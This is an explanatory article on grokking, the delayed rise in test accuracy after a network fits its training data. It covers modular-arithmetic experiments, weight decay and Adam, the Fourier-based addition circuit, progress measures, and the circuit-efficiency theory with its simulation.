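# Grokking and competing circuits: efficiency, weight decay and the slingshot effect

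## What grokking is and how it is studied

Grokking is a large rise in a neural network's test accuracy long after its training accuracy has become near perfect. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples, the training set. Researchers hold back other examples, the test set (many papers on grokking call it the validation set), to check whether the network has learned the rule behind the answers or only memorized them. Test accuracy usually rises mostly while the network is still fitting the training set. In grokking, it stays near chance long after the network has fit the training set, then climbs, often to 100%.

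In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) describe a typical run. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to do division modulo 97. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but test accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000.

### The task and the discovery

Arithmetic modulo 97 works like arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours, numbered 0 to 96. Adding 90 and 10 gives 100, which wraps round to 3. Division reverses multiplication, so 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps round to 1. For a network this is a classification task in which it receives a pair of symbols and picks one of 97 possible answers. Random guessing succeeds about 1% of the time. The symbols carry no numerical meaning, so the symbol for 40 starts out no closer to the symbol for 41 than to the symbol for 3, and the network has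 to infer every relation between them from the training equations. The division table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, since division by zero is undefined. A random part of the table serves as the training set and the rest as the test set.

A team at OpenAI discovered the effect on tables like this one. Power, Burda and colleagues presented it in *Grokking*, first at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (2021) and then in a preprint with the same title (2022). Their tables covered modular addition, subtraction and division, several polynomials, and the composition of permutations of five objects (the group S5). They trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols.

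Their best-known run trained on half of the division table. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely moved before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. At the team's usual 512 equations per step, the network had gone through its 4,656 training equations roughly 10,000 times before test accuracy visibly improved.

The delay depends heavily on how much of the table is in the training set. For S5, with 25 to 30% of the table in the training set, Power and colleagues found that cutting the training data by 1% lengthened the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40 to 50%. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall as the set shrank. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rise nearly together, so there is little grokking. On the polynomial x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, however, the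 network memorised its training set but never generalised within the step limit, even with 95% of the table.

Power and colleagues also compared training methods on S5, giving each 100,000 steps. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, more than halved the number of examples the network needed, compared with most of the other methods. Pulling the weights back towards their starting values instead of towards zero also helped, though less. The team concluded that weight decay helps partly, but not only, because near-zero weights suit these tasks. They used weight decay in most of their experiments but left it out of the million-step division run to show how late generalisation can begin.

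These experiments run on a single graphics processor, and the experimenter knows the true rule and every possible input. This makes small algorithmic tasks convenient for testing theories of generalisation, so most of what follows is based on small networks and artificial data.

### Logits, loss and why training does not stop

The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The cross-entropy loss on one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. The training loss is the average of this loss over the training set, and the test loss is the average over the test set. Accuracy is a cruder measure because it depends only on whether the correct answer has the highest logit,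 while the loss also depends on how far that logit is above the others.

Gradient descent lowers the training loss. At each step it computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed, and moves the weights a short way in the downhill direction:

θ ← θ − η g

Here θ stands for all the weights, g for the gradient, and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. This update does not use the test loss.

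Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its logits by any number c above 1 lowers the cross-entropy training loss further, although no prediction changes. For instance, a training example with three classes might have logit 2 for the correct class and logits 1 and 0 for the other two.

| c | Logits | Probability of correct class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.408 |
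| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 0.143 |
| 5 | 10, 5, 0 | 0.993 | 0.0068 |
| 10 | 20, 10, 0 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, give the general proof, which is short. Write s for the correct logit and r₁, r₂ and so on for the others. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the exponential of s turns the loss into

log(1 + e^(r₁ − s) + e^(r₂ − s) + …)

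If the network is right, every difference r − s is negative. Multiplying by c makes each difference more negative, which shrinks each exponential and therefore the loss. No finite logits reach the minimum, so larger logits can always reduce the cross-entropy further.

The effect can reverse on an example that the network gets wrong. If the first two logits are swapped, so that the correct class has 1 and a wrong class has 2, the loss is 1.41, and doubling the logits raises it to 2.14. If a network has memorised its training set and keeps scaling up its logits, its test loss will therefore tend to rise while its test accuracy stays flat. The loss curves of Power and colleagues fit this, since the test loss in their division run rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling.

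Larger weights produce larger logits. In a three-layer network with no constant terms and the common ReLU units (which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero), multiplying every weight by 1.1 multiplies every logit by 1.1³, or about 1.33. The overall size of the weights is usually measured by the parameter norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Unless something limits the norm, training can keep lowering the loss after a perfect fit by raising the norm, without changing any of the network's answers.

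### Adam and weight decay

The gradient shrinks along with the loss. For the correct logit, it equals the probability of the correct class minus 1, which goes from −0.335 in the first row of the table to −0.000045 in the last. Plain gradient descent would become very slow. Most grokking experiments instead use the Adam optimiser (Kingma and Ba, 2014), which behaves differently when gradients are small.

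Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient:

m ← β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g

v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g²

Both start at zero, and Adam corrects for the bias that this causes early on. It then changes the weight by

−η m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default, that keeps the denominator away from zero. Apart from ε, the size of the gradient cancels. If every gradient became a thousand times smaller, m and √v would both shrink a thousandfold and the step would stay the same. The cancellation fails when gradients get as small as ε. For a steady gradient of 0.001 the step is almost exactly η; at 10⁻⁸ it is half of η, and at 10⁻¹⁰ about 1% of it. In ordinary training nobody needs to think about ε. In a grokking run the network may spend most of its time at very low loss, and there the constant can matter.

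Weight decay counteracts weight growth and comes in two easily confused forms. The first, an L2 penalty, adds (λ/2) times the squared parameter norm to the loss. The penalty's gradient is λθ, so gradient descent pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size. The second form leaves the loss unchanged and shrinks the weights directly at each step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that the two are equivalent for plain gradient descent, once λ is rescaled by the learning rate, but differ for Adam. When the penalty is in the loss, Adam divides its gradient by √v along with the rest of the gradient, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than others of the same size. Their variant, AdamW, keeps the shrinkage out of the running averages, and all weights decay at the same rate.

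The effect of a given weight decay value depends on the formula. Loshchilov and Hutter multiply the weights by 1 − λ at each step. Under that formula, the weight decay of 1 that Power and colleagues report would erase the weights in a single step. The usual software multiplies by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. At Power and colleagues' learning rate of 0.001, the weights shrink by 0.1% per step and, without gradient updates, would halve in about 700 steps. Varma and colleagues also train with AdamW at a weight decay of 1, but their theory treats weight decay as a penalty in the loss, so it only approximates what their optimiser does.

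### The question the explanations answer

Varma and colleagues use "circuit" to mean an internal mechanism by which a network turns inputs into logits. A memorising circuit fits the training examples but fails on unseen ones, while a generalising circuit is right on both. Researchers have worked out in detail a generalising circuit that does modular addition by treating numbers as rotations. A network can contain both kinds of circuit, each contributing to the same logits.

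Two circuits that produce the same logits on every training example have the same training loss, even if they behave differently on other inputs, so the fit to the data gives no reason to prefer one to the other. With 400,000 weights and only a few thousand training equations, a vast number of weight settings fit perfectly. What moves a network from a setting that memorises to one that generalises, and why does this happen so late?

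What causes grokking is still an open question. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) lists the length of the delay as unresolved, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) cautions that similar learning curves can have different causes. A review, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), treats competition between memorising and generalising solutions as one hypothesis among several. It also points to exactly solvable cases of grokking in linear models, so an explanation based on the inner workings of transformers probably can't cover every case.

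Four explanations of grokking have shaped the debate. Varma and colleagues attribute it to efficiency, arguing that a memorising circuit forms first and weight decay then favours a slower-forming generalising circuit that produces equally large logits with a smaller parameter norm. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) argue that the network quickly fits the training data at a weight norm too large for good generalisation, then drifts slowly down to a range of norms where solutions generalise. Thilak and colleagues attribute grokking to the slingshot effect, in which Adam and similar optimisers go through repeated bursts of instability late in training that push the weights into a new region. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue that once the network fits the training data perfectly, the gradient mostly scales up the logits,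 which delays generalisation and, without weight decay or another restraint, eventually causes rounding errors that halt learning.

The run by Thilak and colleagues and the million-step run by Power and colleagues both grokked without weight decay. Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay.

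## What changes inside the network before test accuracy rises

All four explanations concern the delay before test accuracy rises, but the accuracy curve doesn't show what happens inside the network during that delay. For modular addition, researchers know in detail how a fully trained network computes its answers, so they can check how much of that method is in place at any earlier training step.

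In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. An embedding turns each input symbol into a list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads carry information from the two input symbols to the position where the network gives its answer. A layer of 512 neurons then processes the result, and a final set of weights turns it into logits. Every step used the full training set, which was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon fitted these pairs, and test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 steps.

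### Addition as rotation

The trained network places the numbers on a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and the wrap-around takes care of itself because a full turn leads back to the start. The calculation has three steps:

1. The embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
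2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values and combine the products by the angle-addition identities:
 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score
 cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the network can store them as weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo p.

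With p = 7 and k = 1, each number is one seventh of a turn from the next. To add 3 and 5, we start with their cosines and sines, which are −0.901 and 0.434 for 3, and −0.223 and −0.975 for 5. The identities give 0.623 for the cosine of the sum and 0.782 for its sine. These are the coordinates of 1, the right answer because 8 wraps round to 1. The candidate c = 1 scores 0.623² + 0.782² = 1. Its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.62, 3 and 6 score −0.22, and 4 and 5 score −0.90.

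The right answer wins, but only by 0.38. Adding the scores from a second and a third frequency widens the gap:

| Distance of c from the right answer | k = 1 | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| Gap to the best wrong answer | 0.38 | 1.60 | 3.50 |

The waves all peak at the right answer and partly cancel at the wrong ones. This cancellation matters more with a larger modulus. At p = 113, a single wave with k = 14 scores 1 at the right answer and 0.998 at an answer that is off by 8, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost exactly one full turn. Every other frequency, used alone, also has a wrong answer that scores this high. To raise the correct logit 10 above that wrong answer's logit, the network would have to multiply the cosine by about 6,500.

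Nanda and colleagues found that their main network used five frequencies, which they called the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer 8 away from the right one gets 0.998 from frequency 14, but the −0.990 from frequency 35 almost cancels it. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

### How well the algorithm describes the network

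The main tool for finding this algorithm was the Fourier transform, which splits a table of numbers into waves and gives the strength of each. Only six frequencies had appreciable strength in the embedding, and later parts of the network made significant use of five. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed simple products of sines and cosines at a single frequency. A weighted sum of the five terms cos(w(a + b − c)) accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits.

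A close fit could still miss something the network relies on, so Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations, deleting parts of the calculation and measuring the loss again. The intact network had a test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, so what remained of the other components was slightly harmful. The neurons pass the five cosines and five sines to the output along ten directions. When the researchers blocked those directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

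Four more networks, trained the same way from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies each. The frequencies differed between networks. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53.

### Restricted loss, excluded loss and the three phases

Nanda and colleagues then applied the ablations to earlier stages of training. This gave them two progress measures, which are quantities that change gradually and track a capability before it appears in accuracy.

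Restricted loss is the loss when only the constant term and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies are kept in the logits. It estimates how well the trigonometric circuit would do alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are removed and the rest is kept. It estimates how well the network would fit its training set without the trigonometric circuit. The reasoning is that a memorised table of answers spreads over all the frequencies, so removing five of them should barely damage it.

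They also tracked the sum of the squared weights and the Gini coefficient of the embedding and output weights. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is high here when a few frequencies hold most of the strength.

| Phase | Steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls with the training loss |
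| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation the training loss hardly changes, but the excluded loss rises, so the network is coming to depend on the key frequencies even for examples it had already memorised. This method gradually replaces memorisation without changing the answers on the training set. The sum of squared weights falls throughout this phase and more steeply during cleanup, when the Gini coefficient also jumps.

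Test accuracy lags because the logits add the outputs of both circuits. On an unseen pair, the trigonometric circuit favours the right answer, but the memorising circuit adds large and mostly misleading contributions. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, accuracy during training was higher than the full network's. They attribute the visible jump to the removal of the memorising circuit, after the trigonometric one has formed.

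The other four networks went through the same three phases of memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. All five finished memorising by about step 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times, so the time needed to memorise does not determine the length of the delay before test accuracy rises.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, repeated the measurements on a larger scale, with a similar transformer and addition modulo 97. In the 29 runs that grokked, the network fitted its training set within 250 steps but reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. On average, restricted loss had completed half its fall 1,966 steps before the 95% mark, and excluded loss had completed half its rise 1,026 steps before it. This confirms the order of events. The hidden part of the progress also looks shorter than the first study might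 suggest, because average test accuracy was already 16% at 3,000 steps before the 95% mark and about 60% at 1,000 steps before it. Much of the change in both measures therefore overlapped with a visible rise in test accuracy.

### Hidden progress in sparse parity

The term "progress measure" comes from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), which studied a different task, sparse parity. The input is a string of n values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network must learn which k. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets. A guess with two of the three positions right still predicts the label correctly only half the time, so accuracy doesn't show how close the guess is.

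Training curves on this task stay flat for a long time and then drop abruptly. Perhaps training searches at random until it hits the right set. Nanda and colleagues cite a similar suggestion about grokking, by Beren Millidge, in which training wanders among weight settings that fit the data until it reaches one that generalises. Barak and colleagues found several facts that count against random search in parity:

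- A random search sometimes gets lucky early. In a million training runs, none finished far ahead of the typical time.
- Runs with the same starting weights but different random examples took similar times, so the starting weights mattered more than chance during training.
- Searching with more neurons should shorten a random search in proportion. In fact, the benefit of wider networks levelled off.

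Barak and colleagues also found that, even at the first step, the gradient pushes the relevant weights differently from the others. Suppose a single ReLU neuron has all its weights equal to 1, and the label is the product of the first two of five input values. With the loss they use (minus the label times the output), the average gradient raises each of the two relevant weights at a rate of 0.1875 and lowers each of the other three at 0.0625. One neuron can't compute the product, but the direction of change already shows which positions are relevant. When k of n values are relevant, the difference shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2) as n grows, and it takes many examples to detect.

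To track this progress, Barak and colleagues plotted the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This change grew steadily while loss and accuracy plateaued, and it behaved differently when the labels were noise. They also proved, for a simplified network, that when k is at least 3, the fraction of training time spent at 49% error or worse approaches 1 as n grows.

Most of these experiments drew fresh examples at every step, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorise. Accuracy can therefore rise suddenly without a memorising circuit having to disappear first. Nanda and colleagues found something similar with five-digit addition. A transformer that received new examples at each step still learned in abrupt jumps, but with no gap between training and test loss. The gap appeared when they limited the training set to 700 examples. Barak and colleagues likewise saw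 grokking reliably once they trained on small fixed samples with weight decay. An explanation of grokking has to account for both the slow growth of the generalising circuit, which also occurs without memorisation, and the long period when the network fits the training data perfectly but has poor test accuracy.

### Sparse and dense subnetworks

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) studied parity in the setting where grokking occurs. They used 1,000 training strings, each with 40 values, 3 of them relevant. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons. They trained it five times by stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches) with a weight decay of 0.01.

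To see which neurons mattered, Merrill and colleagues removed neurons in order of the size of their incoming weights, smallest first, and stopped before any prediction changed. They call the number of remaining neurons the network's effective size. It fell by orders of magnitude when test accuracy jumped, ending at 6 neurons in three runs and 8 in the other two. These sizes match two hand-built circuits for the product of three values. The standard circuit has one neuron for each of the eight possible combinations of values, and a shorter version needs six. Merrill and colleagues speculate that the trained networks compute the product in these ways. A four-neuron circuit also exists, but none of their runs produced it.

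They then traced the surviving neurons back through training. Until slightly before the jump, these neurons' weights were about as large as those of the rest. Then they grew rapidly while the others shrank. After the jump, the small group alone reproduced the full network's predictions, while the remaining neurons' predictions matched them less and less. The total norm can therefore hide opposite changes in different parts of a network, which complicates any explanation based only on the total.

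In this network, at least, the competing circuits correspond to two different groups of neurons. The two circuits are harder to separate in the addition network, because Nanda and colleagues distinguish them by frequency and the same neurons may be part of both.

Merrill and colleagues also found that a network can do more than memorise before it groks. On the addition table of Power and colleagues, test accuracy before grokking was above chance and matched the share of test pairs that appeared in reverse order in the training set, as if the network had learned that a + b equals b + a and otherwise memorised the answers. The same shortcut may explain part of the 16% in the runs of Mehendale and Chopra. On division, where order matters, test accuracy before grokking was near zero.

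### What the progress measures establish

Restricted and excluded loss give the most direct evidence that a generalising circuit grows while test accuracy is poor. But Nanda and colleagues could compute them only in hindsight, because they had to train the network to the end and find its key frequencies before measuring the losses on saved earlier versions. They mention a variant that removes each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and takes the largest excluded loss. This doesn't require knowing the key frequencies in advance, but it still assumes that the network will do addition with waves, and some networks learn other algorithms. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when test accuracy will jump.

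The measures don't establish what made the circuit grow. Nanda and colleagues infer from the falling sum of squared weights that weight decay probably drives circuit formation. In support, they report that their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a restraint on how the network fits its data). In a typical run without weight decay, excluded loss did not rise, so the trigonometric circuit apparently never formed. The comparison shows that weight decay made a difference under their training conditions, but not how. Weight decay might work through efficiency, as Varma and colleagues argue, or by slowly lowering the overall norm, as Liu and colleagues argue. Either process could produce the three phases.

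Other forms of regularization gave mixed results. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, led to grokking in all three runs at rates of 20% and 50%, but a penalty on the absolute values of the weights never did.

### Measures that do not require the algorithm

For most tasks nobody knows the final algorithm, so several researchers have looked for more general signals. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, computes one from the network's last internal layer. He averages the internal representations of all test examples that share an answer, then divides the mean squared distance between these averages by the mean squared distance of the examples from the average for their answer. This ratio rises when examples with the same answer move closer together and those with different answers move apart.

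Golwala counts a warning when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the warning came 950 ± 250 steps before 95% test accuracy, which the networks reached between steps 4,200 and 5,900. Single runs gave leads of 400 steps on addition, 2,900 on division and 14,800 on the permutation group S5. The total weight norm lagged behind the jump in all eight multiplication runs, but on S5 it gave a warning 12,600 steps ahead, so the ratio's long lead there may be due more to the task than to the ratio itself. Computing the ratio also requires labeled test examples, and anyone who has those can measure test loss directly. All eight multiplication runs grokked, so we can't tell from them how often the ratio gives a false alarm.

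Another candidate, the Fourier inverse participation ratio, gives false alarms. This ratio is high when each unit's weights form a single wave. Mehendale and Chopra found that it rose before test accuracy reached 95% in nearly every transformer that grokked, but it also rose in all seven that memorised and never grokked. The Gini coefficient measures a similar kind of concentration, so it may have the same fault.

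Complexity measures tend to change most after test accuracy has already risen. The effective rank of a weight matrix estimates how many independent directions it uses. In the same transformers, this rank for the weights that feed the neurons fell most steeply about 900 steps after the network reached 95% test accuracy. To test whether low rank causes generalisation, Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank from the start of training. With a limit of 32 directions, more than twice the 13 that the finished solution needs, the networks took 14,350 steps on average to reach 95%, against 14,100 in a matched control without the limit. Tighter limits delayed grokking or prevented it in some runs. A similar limit on the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking. They conclude that falling rank is a sign of grokking and does not cause it.

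The table compares these measures by when they change relative to 95% test accuracy.

| Measure | What it requires | Task | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss, half-way down | final key frequencies | addition mod 97, 29 runs | 1,966 ± 647 steps before |
| Excluded loss, half-way up | final key frequencies | addition mod 97, 29 runs | 1,026 ± 646 steps before |
| Golwala's distance ratio | labelled test examples | multiplication mod 97, 8 runs | 950 ± 250 steps before |
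| Total weight norm, down by a quarter | weights only | multiplication mod 97, 8 runs | 450 ± 200 steps after |
| Effective rank, steepest fall | weights only | addition mod 97, 29 runs | 905 ± 506 steps after |

Leads from other papers are hard to add to such a table because papers define the onset of grokking differently. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) dates it from 99% test accuracy. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), which goes beyond arithmetic to command sequences and nested brackets, requires 98% at three evaluations in a row. When accuracy takes thousands of steps to climb, a stricter definition alone lengthens every lead because it dates grokking later.

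*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) proposes two signals that can be calculated from attention patterns, which the network already computes, without labels or knowledge of the algorithm. An attention pattern records how strongly a head draws on each position in the input. The first signal is the average cosine similarity between the patterns of different heads in the same layer, which equals 1 when all heads attend identically. The second is the standard deviation, across heads, of the entropy of their patterns. A pattern's entropy is high when the head divides its attention evenly.

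Verma trained a four-layer transformer with eight heads per layer on addition modulo 97. Similarity between heads rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time of grokking, then fell to 0.88 while test accuracy held. In 50 runs at a weight decay of 1, the rise came in epochs 100 to 200 (an epoch is one pass through the training set) and the heads diverged in epochs 1,000 to 3,000. Most of the change in these signals comes with the jump in test accuracy or after it. Resetting two of the eight heads reduced the later spread in entropy, but every network in that test still grokked.

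Verma also tried to predict from a network's state at epoch 1,000 whether it would generalise and stay accurate, never grok, or later lose its accuracy. A statistical model trained on 998 runs combined the attention signals with others, such as weight decay and the weight norm. On 50 new runs it scored 0.799, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was below the 0.85 Verma had set in advance as the standard for a predictor, so Verma describes the signals as "correlational only".

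## The efficiency explanation and its mathematics

Varma and colleagues attribute the growth of the generalising circuit during the delay to weight decay. After the network fits the training data perfectly, larger logits still reduce the training loss, while weight decay shrinks the weights. A circuit that produces large logits from small weights can reduce the loss with a smaller weight decay penalty. They call such a circuit efficient, and they expect training to strengthen it and weaken circuits that need larger weights for the same logits.

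Their explanation has three ingredients:

1. The network can form a generalising circuit as well as a memorising one, and both fit the training set.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalising circuit forms more slowly.

As the generalising circuit develops, the network can reach the same training loss with smaller weights by relying more on that circuit and less on the memorising one. Test accuracy rises when the generalising circuit becomes dominant. The explanation also assumes that there are no intermediate circuits between the two kinds, because a series of them would make the rise gradual.

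### Earlier versions of the idea

Nanda and colleagues sketched a similar argument in an appendix to their study of modular addition. They reasoned that a memorised table becomes more complex with every example, while the complexity of a rule stays the same. Once the training set is large enough, the rule must be simpler than the table, and regularisation then favours it. They also suggested that the rule is harder to reach in training, which would explain the delay.

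Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, turned the same ingredients into a small model. They treat a network as a set of "patterns", or ways of classifying inputs. The probability that a pattern classifies a training example correctly follows an S-shaped curve over training time t:

p(t) = γ / (1 + e^(−r(t − b)))

Here γ is the highest probability the pattern can reach, r is its learning speed and b is the midpoint of its rise. The network gets a training example right if any pattern does. Each pattern has a score from 0 to 1 for how well it generalises. Where several patterns work, the model normally averages their scores to get the test accuracy.

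If a fast pattern has a score of 0 and a slow one has a score of 1, averaging their scores gives a test accuracy of 50% once both are fully developed. To let accuracy rise to 100%, Davies and colleagues make the slow pattern "preferred", meaning that only its score counts wherever it works. The model then produces a grokking curve.

A third pattern that is quick to learn and works fairly well on unseen inputs produces double descent, where test performance improves, worsens and improves again. Davies and colleagues found such a pattern in the division task, where the network learns early that 0 divided by anything is 0, causing a small bump in test accuracy. They also trained division networks of different widths for the same number of steps and saw similar delayed generalisation as width increased.

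The preference in this model represents any bias in training towards some solutions. Davies and colleagues specify it by hand, while Varma and colleagues identify it with a low parameter norm. Researchers can measure the norm, and its dependence on the amount of data leads to new predictions.

### How weight decay divides the work

Suppose a network's logits are the sum of the logits from several circuits. We scale each circuit so that all of them produce the same logits on the training examples, and write P for a circuit's parameter norm at that scale. A lower P means a more efficient circuit. The network can strengthen or weaken each circuit by multiplying its logits by a weight w ≥ 0.

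The next step is to work out the norm of a circuit with weight w. To multiply its logits by w, a ReLU network with κ layers and no constant terms has to multiply all its parameters by w^(1/κ), which makes the norm w^(1/κ)P. Varma and colleagues adopt this formula for circuits in general and let κ be any positive number. The total loss is then

L = L_train(w₁ + w₂ + …) + (α/2)(w₁^(2/κ)P₁² + w₂^(2/κ)P₂² + …)

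where α is the strength of weight decay. Since all the circuits give the same logits on the training set, the training loss depends only on the sum of the weights. The problem reduces to dividing a given total among the circuits at the lowest penalty.

Adding a little weight to a circuit raises the penalty at the rate

(α/κ) P² w^(2/κ − 1)

We can think of this rate as the price of extra weight, and its behaviour depends on κ.

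If κ is below 2, the exponent is positive. The price starts at zero and rises with w, so every circuit gets some weight. At the minimum all the prices must be equal, since otherwise the network could lower the penalty by moving weight from an expensive circuit to a cheap one. Setting the prices equal gives

w ∝ P^(−2κ/(2 − κ))

If κ is above 2, the penalty per unit of weight falls as w grows, and the total penalty is lowest when the most efficient circuit has all the weight. Suppose two circuits have weights a and b, and the first has the lower P. Because 2/κ is less than 1, (a + b)^(2/κ) is no larger than a^(2/κ) + b^(2/κ), so moving all the weight to the first circuit lowers the penalty. The same holds at κ = 2, where the penalty per unit of weight is constant for each circuit and lowest for the most efficient one. These two cases make up the main theorem of Varma and colleagues, Theorem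 D.4, for ordinary weight decay.

In a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP, Varma and the host compared the two cases to investment. The penalty grows as the square of the norm. If the logits grow faster than that, returns increase and it is better to put all the norm into the best circuit. If they grow more slowly, returns diminish and it is better to spread the norm over several circuits.

In their simulation, Varma and colleagues use κ = 1.2, with P = 1 for the generalising circuit and P = 2 for the memorising one. The exponent −2κ/(2 − κ) is then −3, so the generalising circuit has 8 times the weight of the memorising one. The table below gives the sum of the squared norms for four ways of dividing a total weight of 9, with κ = 3 for comparison.

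| Generalising weight | Memorising weight | Squared norm, κ = 1.2 | Squared norm, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 38.9 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 1 | 36.0 | 8.0 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 61.3 | 13.6 |
| 0 | 9 | 155.8 | 17.3 |

At κ = 1.2, keeping a little of the memorising circuit gives a lower penalty than removing it, but at κ = 3 even one unit of memorising weight nearly doubles the penalty. The mixture also becomes lopsided well before κ reaches 2. With the same values of P, the ratio is 64 to 1 at κ = 1.5 and about 262,000 to 1 at κ = 1.8.

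The theorem assumes that each circuit has its own parameters and that circuits interact only by adding their logits. Varma said on AXRP that this is "completely unrealistic", though he thinks the model still predicts well. In real networks, he said, the memorising and generalising solutions get much of their norm from the same weights, with far more overlap than chance would produce.

He also pointed out that a network with spare capacity can strengthen a circuit with a smaller increase in squared norm by copying it than by scaling it up. In the model, this holds whenever κ is below 2. At κ = 1.2, two copies at half strength have 63% of the squared norm of one copy at full strength. If the network makes a second copy of the generalising circuit, the weights become 8, 8 and 1, and the memorising circuit's share falls from 11% to 6%. The exact ratio in the theorem therefore depends on which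 circuits we assume to exist.

### The two-table simulation

The theorem describes where training should end. Varma and colleagues built a simple model to see whether the three ingredients also produce the delay. It has two fixed lookup tables and 113 possible answers. On a training input, both tables give the correct answer a logit of 1 and every other answer 0. On a test input, the generalising table gives 1 to the correct answer and the memorising table gives 1 to a wrong answer. Training changes only the weight on each table.

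The weight on each table is the product of two numbers called subweights, which gradient descent adjusts. The gradient on one subweight is proportional to the other, so a table's weight grows slowly when both its subweights are tiny. The first subweight of each table starts at 0. The second starts at 1 for the memorising table and at 0.005 for the generalising one.

With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step raises the memorising table's first subweight to about 0.0099 and the generalising table's to about 0.00005. Multiplying each by its table's second subweight gives a logit of about 0.0099 for memorising and 0.00000025 for generalising, so the memorising logit is about 40,000 times larger.

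The memorising table grows until weight decay balances the remaining push from the training loss. The same push acts on the generalising table, where weight decay is still close to zero because the table's weight is tiny. Its two subweights therefore keep growing, each speeding up the other, and the growth becomes significant by about step 2,500. As the combined logit rises, the push weakens and no longer offsets weight decay on the memorising table, which shrinks. The total norm falls because the generalising table needs less parameter norm to produce the same logit.

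Without weight decay, the update rule in this model would push both tables equally at every step, and the generalising logit would stay at exactly one 40,000th of the memorising logit however long training lasted. But some real networks grok without weight decay, and *When Data Falls Short* (2025) uses such runs, in which the norm rose, to dispute the efficiency account.

Removing the ingredients one at a time changes the outcome:

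- **No generalising table.** Nothing in the model can answer a test input correctly, so this case needs no simulation.
- **A less efficient generalising table.** Varma and colleagues raised its P from 1 to 4 and left the memorising table at 2. The generalising table never grew, and test loss stayed high. By the theorem its best share is one ninth of the total weight, which would still be too little to win on any test input.
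- **Equal speeds.** When both second subweights start at 1, the generalising table is at least as strong as the memorising one throughout. Test loss falls along with training loss, and there is no grokking.

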